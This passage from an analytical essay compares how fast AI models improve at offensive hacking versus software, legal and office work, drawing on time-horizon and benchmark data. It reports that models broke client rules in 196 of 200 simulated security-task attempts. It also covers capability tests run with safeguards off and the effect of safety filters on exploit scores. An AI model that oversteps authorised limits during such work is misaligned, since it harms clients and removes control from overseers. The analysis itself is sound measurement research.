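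Test design probably accounts for much less of the difference in ability than of the gap in scores. The 38% comes from attacks on real products, some of which would take specialists days, and the 29% comes from freelance projects that typically take a day or two. If the model were equally good at both kinds of work, it should do considerably better on the freelance projects.

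## Whether offensive cybersecurity is improving faster than other work

A model can be much better at hacking than at office work without improving faster at it. Suppose the hacking tasks it can complete are 16 times as long as the office tasks it can complete, and both lengths double every five months. The ratio stays at 16, and office work stays 20 months (four doublings) behind. Models are improving faster at hacking only if the doubling time for hacking tasks is shorter.

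A doubling time of T months converts to growth per year like this:

growth per year = 2^(12/T)

When doubling times are short, small differences between them have a large effect on yearly growth. A length grows twofold in a year if it doubles every 12 months, fourfold if it doubles every 6 months, and eightfold if it doubles every 4 months.

### AISI's narrow suite

AISI used its narrow suite to estimate how fast models are improving at hacking. It gave every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, then fitted an exponential curve to the 80% horizons of the best models at each date.

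In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026 AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. AISI fitted the curve to only a few models, so it repeated the calculation leaving out one model each time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. A model with perfect scores on tasks of up to 12 hours could have an 80% horizon of 15 hours or 150 hours.

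The token cap may also hide some of the growth. It keeps the comparison between old and new models consistent, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so their lead would probably be larger with a bigger budget. AISI's cyber ranges allow bigger budgets and longer attacks, but AISI had only two ranges at the time, too few to estimate a horizon.

### Lyptus Research and its pilot

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that models' time horizons on hacking tasks have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

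When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimates. A hacking horizon therefore means little without its token budget. Lyptus takes the result as a sign that its estimate of the pace of progress is still too low, which would be true if older models gained less from the extra tokens.

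The study grew out of a hobby project that Peters, a software engineer, began in mid-2025. Peters combined five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second commands to a 25-hour competition challenge, and found that models' 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months. The best models' horizon was only 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time.

Only 40 of the 552 task times came from real attempts, each by the first team to solve the challenge in a competition. Such teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hires, which could explain much of the tenfold difference. Peters estimated the other times, mostly with AI assistance. Each model had one attempt per task. Peters and Jack Payne then planned an extension with repeated attempts, a paid expert's time estimates and tasks based on real vulnerabilities.

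The two studies' results shouldn't be combined into one trend. Going from 6 minutes in mid-2025 to three hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would take almost five doublings in about eight months, a much faster rate than either study found. Most of that jump must come from differences in the studies' tasks, human completion times and token budgets.

The long-run trends also disagree. Both start with GPT-2, a 2019 model, but horizons double every 5 months in one and every 9.8 months in the other. Much of the difference comes from the horizon assigned to GPT-2. Lyptus puts it at 30 seconds, but if horizons had doubled every 5 months on the way to 6 minutes, it would have been a small fraction of a second. A long-run rate depends heavily on how one scores a model that could do almost nothing, so the estimates that start in 2024 are more useful here.

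### Hacking beside software engineering

METR has the longest series for software. In a January revision that gave newer models a different set of tasks, METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time as before, about 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that revision, estimates a faster doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

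| Kind of task | Source | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Hacking | Lyptus, in The Decoder | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Software | METR | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Software | METR's data, calculated by AISI | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Software | METR's data, in *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 11-fold |

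The fairest comparison is between AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 months for software. Both estimates use an 80% success rate, start in late 2024 and leave out Mythos Preview. They suggest software is improving slightly faster, but 4.2 months is within the range AISI got for hacking by leaving out one model at a time. The 3.5-month figure is less comparable because it includes models from earlier in 2024 and uses a 50% success rate.

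Hacking might have improved faster than software work after February. Mythos Preview was far above the hacking trend, but when AISI added it to the software series, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. However, METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that on the day METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If neither test could measure the model properly, comparing the two jumps can't show which skill improved more.

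The two series also overlap. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so progress in hacking raises its "software" horizon too. This would make any real difference between the two rates look smaller than it is.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results, treating the human times as less certain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons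 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR may have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks than on its easier ones, but this possible bias remains untested. If it did, its time estimates for the harder tasks would be too low, and so would the newest models' time horizons. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's figure. AISI's suite could have a similar problem, since it has few human times for its six longest tasks.

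### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also looked for the same pattern outside METR's own tasks, using public scores from nine existing tests and estimates of how long their tasks take people. Progress was exponential or faster in every field where METR could estimate a horizon, but the rates varied a lot. The horizon for competition mathematics doubled about every 3 months, growing 16-fold per year. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double its horizon, which is 1.5-fold growth per year.

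Computer use is the closest of these fields to office work. In 2025, time horizons for operating websites and desktop software were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold difference is about 5.6 doublings, which would take just under two years at 4 months each. This matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

None of the nine tests was devoted to hacking, though METR listed a hacking test among its ideas for future work, and none covered legal work, design or consulting. METR warns that most benchmarks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them. The similar growth rates may therefore hold only for tasks that are cheap to run and score. Epoch AI gives the same caution about its own finding that progress has accelerated.

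METR could not calculate a useful horizon for tests on which task length barely affected success, so it excluded any test with a slope β below 0.25 in its formula. It excluded video questions because models did almost as well on hour-long videos as on short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance coding, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed, so METR advised against calculating a horizon in dollars.

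### Why the Remote Labor Index has no doubling time

The Remote Labor Index runs into the same difficulty. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later. Percentages are awkward for measuring such a rise because they cannot go below 0 or above 100, so statisticians often use log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of success rose from −3.66 to −1.67, a gain of about 2.0, so the odds of success grew sevenfold. Anthropic's later figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 would bring the gain to 3.3 over 13 months, almost the same monthly pace, though Anthropic may have used a different setup.

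In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon adds β to the log-odds of success on a given task, so a gain of 2.0 in log-odds equals 2.0/β doublings. The table shows what this gain would mean for several values of β, treating Fable 5's 15.8% as its chance of success on the median project, which takes 11.5 hours.

| Slope β | Fable 5's 50% horizon | Doublings in eight months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
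| 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.3 | 2.4 months |
| 0.25 | 7 minutes | 8 | 1 month |
| 0.1 | 0.4 seconds | 20 | 12 days |
| 0 | None | None | None |

Success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer, so the slope is about zero or slightly negative. At zero there is no horizon to double, and with a negative slope the formula wrongly gives a better model a shorter horizon. The results therefore don't support using a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's software tasks and would imply that freelance work is improving much faster than hacking.

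Even the gain of 2.0 is uncertain, because the first score is based on six successes. Allowing for chance alone, the true gain could be from about 1.1 to 2.9. The Center also gave the newer models better software, more time and a critic agent, so some of the gain did not come from the models.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Some paid work gets harder for models as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The others come from METR's formula, assuming the typical task length is the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

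| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, close to the estimates for hacking. The 80% horizon grew more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. Newer models' success rates fell less steeply as tasks got longer, so they improved more on long tasks than one would infer from the 50% horizon alone, but became only slightly more reliable on short ones.

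This 80% estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from results on tasks of 2 hours or more to tasks of about 15 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's more detailed data. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam estimates this horizon at 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for similar work at Google.

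The gap between nineteen months for research tasks and AISI's 4.7 months for hacking is the best evidence that hacking is improving faster than other work. However, it compares real research tasks with self-contained hacking tests, and models may become reliable more slowly when they attack real systems. A fair comparison would need an 80% horizon for real intrusions. Success also varied widely with the kind of research task. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

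### Which claims of "faster" hold up

Log-odds allow a comparison between hacking and work that has no time horizon. The table uses results on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on four kinds of professional work.

| Test | Rise in best score | Time | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking | 10% to 82% | About 21 months | 2.1 |
| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | 2.5% to 15.8% | About 8 months | 3.0 |
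| GDPval: office deliverables | 47.6% to 84.9% | Under a year | Over 1.8 |
| OpenAI: research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 1.8 |
| MIT FutureTech: text tasks of about 90 minutes | 60% to 70% | About 15 months | 0.4 |

Hacking's rate of improvement falls in the middle of the range. These rates also lack a common unit, because some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The rates cover different periods, and models may have seen some of the older Cybench challenges in training. The table is therefore too weak to rank hacking and professional work by rate of improvement, but it does not support the claim that hacking is improving faster than professional work as a whole.

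Better data exist for comparing hacking with software engineering, but they don't support the claim that models have improved faster at hacking. They do indicate that the length of self-contained hacking tasks models can complete has grown roughly four- to sixfold per year since 2024, and that the strongest models have since exceeded that trend.

AI models could still be improving faster at hacking than at work that depends mainly on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such work, but not how quickly they are improving. Measuring their progress would require a dependable way to score the work.

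## Comparisons that separate the explanations

Hacking tests and office tests differ both in their subject and in what counts as success, so a gap between them can't show which difference matters. It is more informative to hold one fixed and change the other. The four views of the gap make these predictions:

| View | Same subject, but a person judges the work instead of a program | Same kind of success, but a different subject |
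|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks | Scores fall, mostly on qualities that no program checks | Scores depend on how much practice developers gave the model |
| Repeated attempts | Scores fall if the model can no longer see its failures | Scores hold up wherever feedback is as fast |
| Scattered context and unstated standards | Scores fall, but a full brief restores much of the loss | Scores fall if the facts are harder to find |
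| Test design | Scores fall because the pass mark is higher | Scores hold up once the tasks are equally hard |

All four explanations predict lower scores when a person judges the work, so the details of each drop are more useful for telling them apart than the drop itself. If AI models did better at hacking just because the subject suited them, they would do well at security work under any grading method.

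### Eleven fields in one test

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which tests the same models in 11 fields. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, including security, finance, law, biology, chip design, software engineering and quantitative trading.

The test has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. Each takes place in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. SemiAnalysis averages the success rate over three attempts and gives every field equal weight. These were the best results at launch, with scores from SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard and costs from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*:

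| Model | Overall score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | No public price |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | – |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of 19 law tasks would fail all of them about one time in seven, but it is very unlikely that every model would.

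The rest of the test was hard too. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in finance and law, it averaged only about 15% across the other nine fields. SemiAnalysis publishes its results by field only in a chart, whose scale is marked up to 40%, so the best security score was probably not much higher than that. GDPx therefore shows a much smaller contrast than the one between Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run, and the Remote Labor Index.

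One of the finance tasks supports the context explanation. In a simulated purchase of a majority stake in a snack company, the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Opus 5.5 scored zero in finance but came first in quantitative trading, which is also about money. Trading also offers better feedback and easier training, because a program can test a strategy on past prices. The comparison suggests that the subject matters less than how the work is set up and checked, but it can't show which of those differences is responsible.

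Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same developer sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses. If performance depended only on the nature of each field, models from different developers would all have the same strengths and weaknesses. Training choices could make one developer's models alike, which supports the training explanation. Safeguards could also do this, since a developer often uses similar filters on several models.

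### Tasks from companies that sell training data

The GDPx tasks came from fourteen start-ups whose business is selling training data to AI companies. The start-ups have the expertise to write hard, realistic tasks, but their involvement makes the scores difficult to compare across fields.

In most fields, a single company supplied the tasks. Arithmetic wrote the security tasks, Chakra wrote the law tasks and Living Context wrote the finance tasks. A difference between security and law scores may therefore come from differences in how Arithmetic and Chakra write tasks. If Chakra writes harder tasks, models will do worse in law even if they are equally good at both subjects.

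The suppliers also had a reason to make the tasks hard, because a company that sells training data benefits if a test reveals a weakness its data could fix. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write a task that models solve less than 20% of the time, and a score of 12% is what we would expect from tasks written to meet that target. Developers might also have bought similar practice tasks from some of the suppliers, which would raise scores in those fields. SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first try, but a fair, well-made task can still be much harder than one in another field.

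GDPx mainly supports the sceptical view. Its scores are success rates on tasks whose difficulty the testers chose, so they don't show how much better models are at one profession than another.

### What safeguards do to security scores

Safeguards make GDPx's security results even harder to interpret. Meta's Muse models came first, followed by Google's two Gemini models and then the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. Kan and colleagues attribute part of this order to the filters on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and call Muse Wonder Full the best security model "available". The ranking is useful to a customer choosing a model, but it is a poor measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do, since AISI saw it take over a hardened network with the model's safeguards off.

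The filters sometimes intervene in security, biology and alignment, which covers whether models behave as people want. Without these three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. Because the 11 fields have equal weight, multiplying an overall score by 11 gives the sum of the field scores, which is 132 points for Opus 5.5 and about 106 for GPT-6 Astra. Since Opus 5.5 loses its lead without the filtered fields, it must have outscored GPT-6 Astra by at least 26 points across those three, or about 9 points per field. That is a large gap on a test whose best overall score is 12%.

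Blocked requests may not explain all of the difference in scores. Models also lose marks in alignment for their own behaviour, and some may be better at biology. But filters can only lower a security score, and they rarely affect finance or law, so GDPx probably understates the gap between security and those two fields.

GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer security requests, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. OpenAI offers it only to defenders it has vetted. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives these results:

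| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro: find flaws over a long search | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym: build a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The largest gain was in building exploits, the kind of request a safety filter is most likely to block. But OpenAI had also updated the model, so some of the gain probably came from better skills. Testing the same model with and without its filters would isolate their effect.

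Filters can also change which model a test measures, because Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in place of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on all of the ProgramBench test, so a score listed under Fable 5's name would have measured Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's new data retention rules, and so lost a way to check whether the model had seen the answers before.

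Testers can limit how much filters distort the results by counting blocked requests separately. Suppose a model succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, fails on 40 and has 20 blocked. Its success rate without filters would be between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the blocked tasks it would have completed, and readers couldn't work out that range from a report that gave only the 40%.

### Defending, and attacking by a professional's rules

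Most security tests measure attacks. The roughly fifteen that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* draws on mostly measure how well models build exploits. Defensive work includes finding and patching flaws, which programs can often check. It also includes tasks that depend on judgment, such as deciding which alarms matter and explaining an intrusion to managers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index for defenders in September. It combines three tests, none of which requires an exploit:

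- **CWE-Bench-AA** has 120 private tasks. The model learns which part of a real project to worry about, then has to find the flaw and patch it without breaking anything that should work.
- **DeepsecBench-AA** compares the flaws a model reports with a list that experts have confirmed.
- **CyberGym-E2E-AA** has 131 tasks, each from a different project. The model has to find a memory error, reproduce it and patch it.

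These tasks are defensive, but much of the checking is still automatic, so the training and retry explanations predict that models will do well at them. An older result supports this. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Patching was only somewhat harder than finding, which counts against the idea that models have a special talent for attack.

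Human review also slows patching at scale. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, its security tool had scanned more than 30 million code changes. The Decoder reports that the tool automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed and that human reviewers confirmed another 70,000. A person still has to approve every change. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the bottleneck in security has moved from finding flaws to patching them.

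Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response to the Cyber Index, which does not yet measure how well models detect an intrusion, sort alarms or report to managers. Those tasks would be the best test of whether models do badly at security work when it resembles office work.

Another comparison stays within hacking but changes what counts as a successful attack. BB Arena tests models on 100 private web challenges, without source code or hints. Each challenge has four stages, and a model gets credit only if it proves all four. By late November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. A model with an independent 68% chance of passing each stage would complete all four only about 21% of the time, so the strict pass mark could explain much of the low score. This supports the sceptics, because an attack test with an all-or-nothing standard can produce a score similar to one from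 a test of freelance work.

BB Arena's results also limit how much repeated attempts can explain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 challenges, 17 of them on the first attempt, so further attempts added only four. But an agent can correct itself many times within one attempt, and feedback should help most there. BB Arena sells similar challenges for training AI, so it shares the GDPx suppliers' interest in showing that models have room to improve.

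Professional attackers also have to follow rules. A client might forbid a hired tester from touching certain systems, and a tester who ignored this would fail even after getting in. GDPx's alignment field includes security tasks with rules. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 attempts. If a client insisted on every rule, at most 2% of those attempts could have been acceptable, even if they all reached their technical goal.

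The training explanation fits better than missing context, because the rules were part of the task. If developers reward a model for recovering a flag and don't penalise it for breaking rules, training doesn't teach it to follow them. Developers could add that penalty, since a program can detect many kinds of forbidden action. If rule-breaking then fell quickly, that would confirm the training explanation.

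### Code that works and code that a maintainer would merge

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because automatic tests and a person can grade the same code. The model, the task and the time allowed stay the same, and safeguards rarely matter. The tests check whether the code behaves correctly. A maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts, also wants readable code that follows the project's conventions.

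METR compared automatic tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), using 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. When METR's staff reviewed the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to merge. Common faults included missing tests, poor documentation and messy code. The reviewers estimated that fixing each change would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand.

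That model is now old and the sample was small. METR later asked maintainers to judge more recent AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

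The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode 2.0 test around the maintainer's standard. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison Anthropic published when it released the model in November 2026. OpenAI's launch charts also include FrontierCode 2.0, and thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the best Anthropic and OpenAI models had similar top scores on most of the tests in those charts. The strongest models therefore still have a lot of room to improve in coding, the field where developers have given them the most practice. FrontierCode uses different tasks from METR's studies, so its score can't show whether the gap between working code and acceptable code has narrowed.

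These results support the training explanation most. Code that passes its tests earns a reward even if it is badly documented, so training does little to teach documentation unless someone grades that as well. The results support the context explanation less, because a model can infer a project's unwritten conventions from the existing code, and most projects want the tests and documentation that were missing.

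The comparison also gives sceptics some support, because the same code can score 38% or zero depending on who grades it. Automatic tests aren't perfect either. SemiAnalysis' quality check flagged nearly half the tasks in one popular coding test as broken, according to Under30CEO. But the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge reflects more than grading, because someone has to spend those 26 minutes before the project can use the code.

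The same comparison would be useful in security. A crude exploit is like code that passes its tests, because it works and nobody has to maintain it, whereas a patch has to satisfy a maintainer. If models were judged only by the maintainer's standard, their apparent advantage in security would probably shrink, at least in defensive work.

### Right answers and finished office work

Programs can check some office tasks too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent, the spreadsheet test, which counts a question only if the model gets it right on all five attempts. It got each of the other questions right at most four times out of five, so its average accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and 92.5%. Even at 92.5%, an employer couldn't rely on an answer without checking it.

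Harvey LAB-AA, the strict legal test, requires a finished piece of work. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed it more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. If so, Fable 5.2 passed less than half the time, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. Fable 5.2 is among the best models overall, yet it evidently has difficulty producing acceptable legal work. Such a large gap between two models of similar general ability also suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal, which fits the training explanation.

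The two tests differ in length as well as in the kind of work. A spreadsheet question has one answer, while a legal assignment has many requirements. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements 92.5% of the time would meet all of them only 21% of the time. The number of requirements alone could therefore explain a large drop from spreadsheet questions to legal work. A fair comparison would need a legal assignment with a single checkable answer, or a set of 20 linked spreadsheet questions with no partial credit.

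Two other tests show how much scores can change when the field stays roughly the same but the tester differs. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on law, investment banking and consulting. Experts role-played 33 simulated projects, with one as the customer and others in roles such as partner or associate, and left an average of 166 files per project. The best model scored 24% in January 2026. Qwen4 Max scored 59.1% on a later version run by Artificial Analysis (*APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*).

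Qwen3.8 Max came third on that version of APEX, behind a model that scored 47.1%. It was also tested on GDPx, where every model scored zero in law. The APEX score combines law with banking and consulting, so a model might do well overall and still be weak in law. But the size of the gap between the two results supports the sceptics' warning that a percentage from one test is weak evidence about a whole profession. The context explanation can also account for some of the gap, since the GDPx finance task has about 12 times as many files as the average APEX project.

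One tax question distinguishes between the explanations better than either pair of tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 simulated tax jobs with 1,789 files. In one, a client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that Anna would meet this condition on either date.

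It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying for the tax break around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and took several months to rearrange, she could lose the tax break without ever knowing there was a deadline. Anna hadn't asked about one, but a good tax adviser would have warned her.

The subject, the client and the files are the same for both parts of the answer. Once someone had added the deadline to a marking list, a program could check it as easily as the two dates. The agent had the necessary information, and the calculation was no harder, but the agent failed to identify the deadline as something the client would want to know. This strongly supports the part of the context explanation about unstated standards, and it doesn't depend on scattered files. Surge AI sells training data and chose the example, so the example may be unusually clear. It still shows that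 automatic checking helps only after a person has worked out what the client needs.
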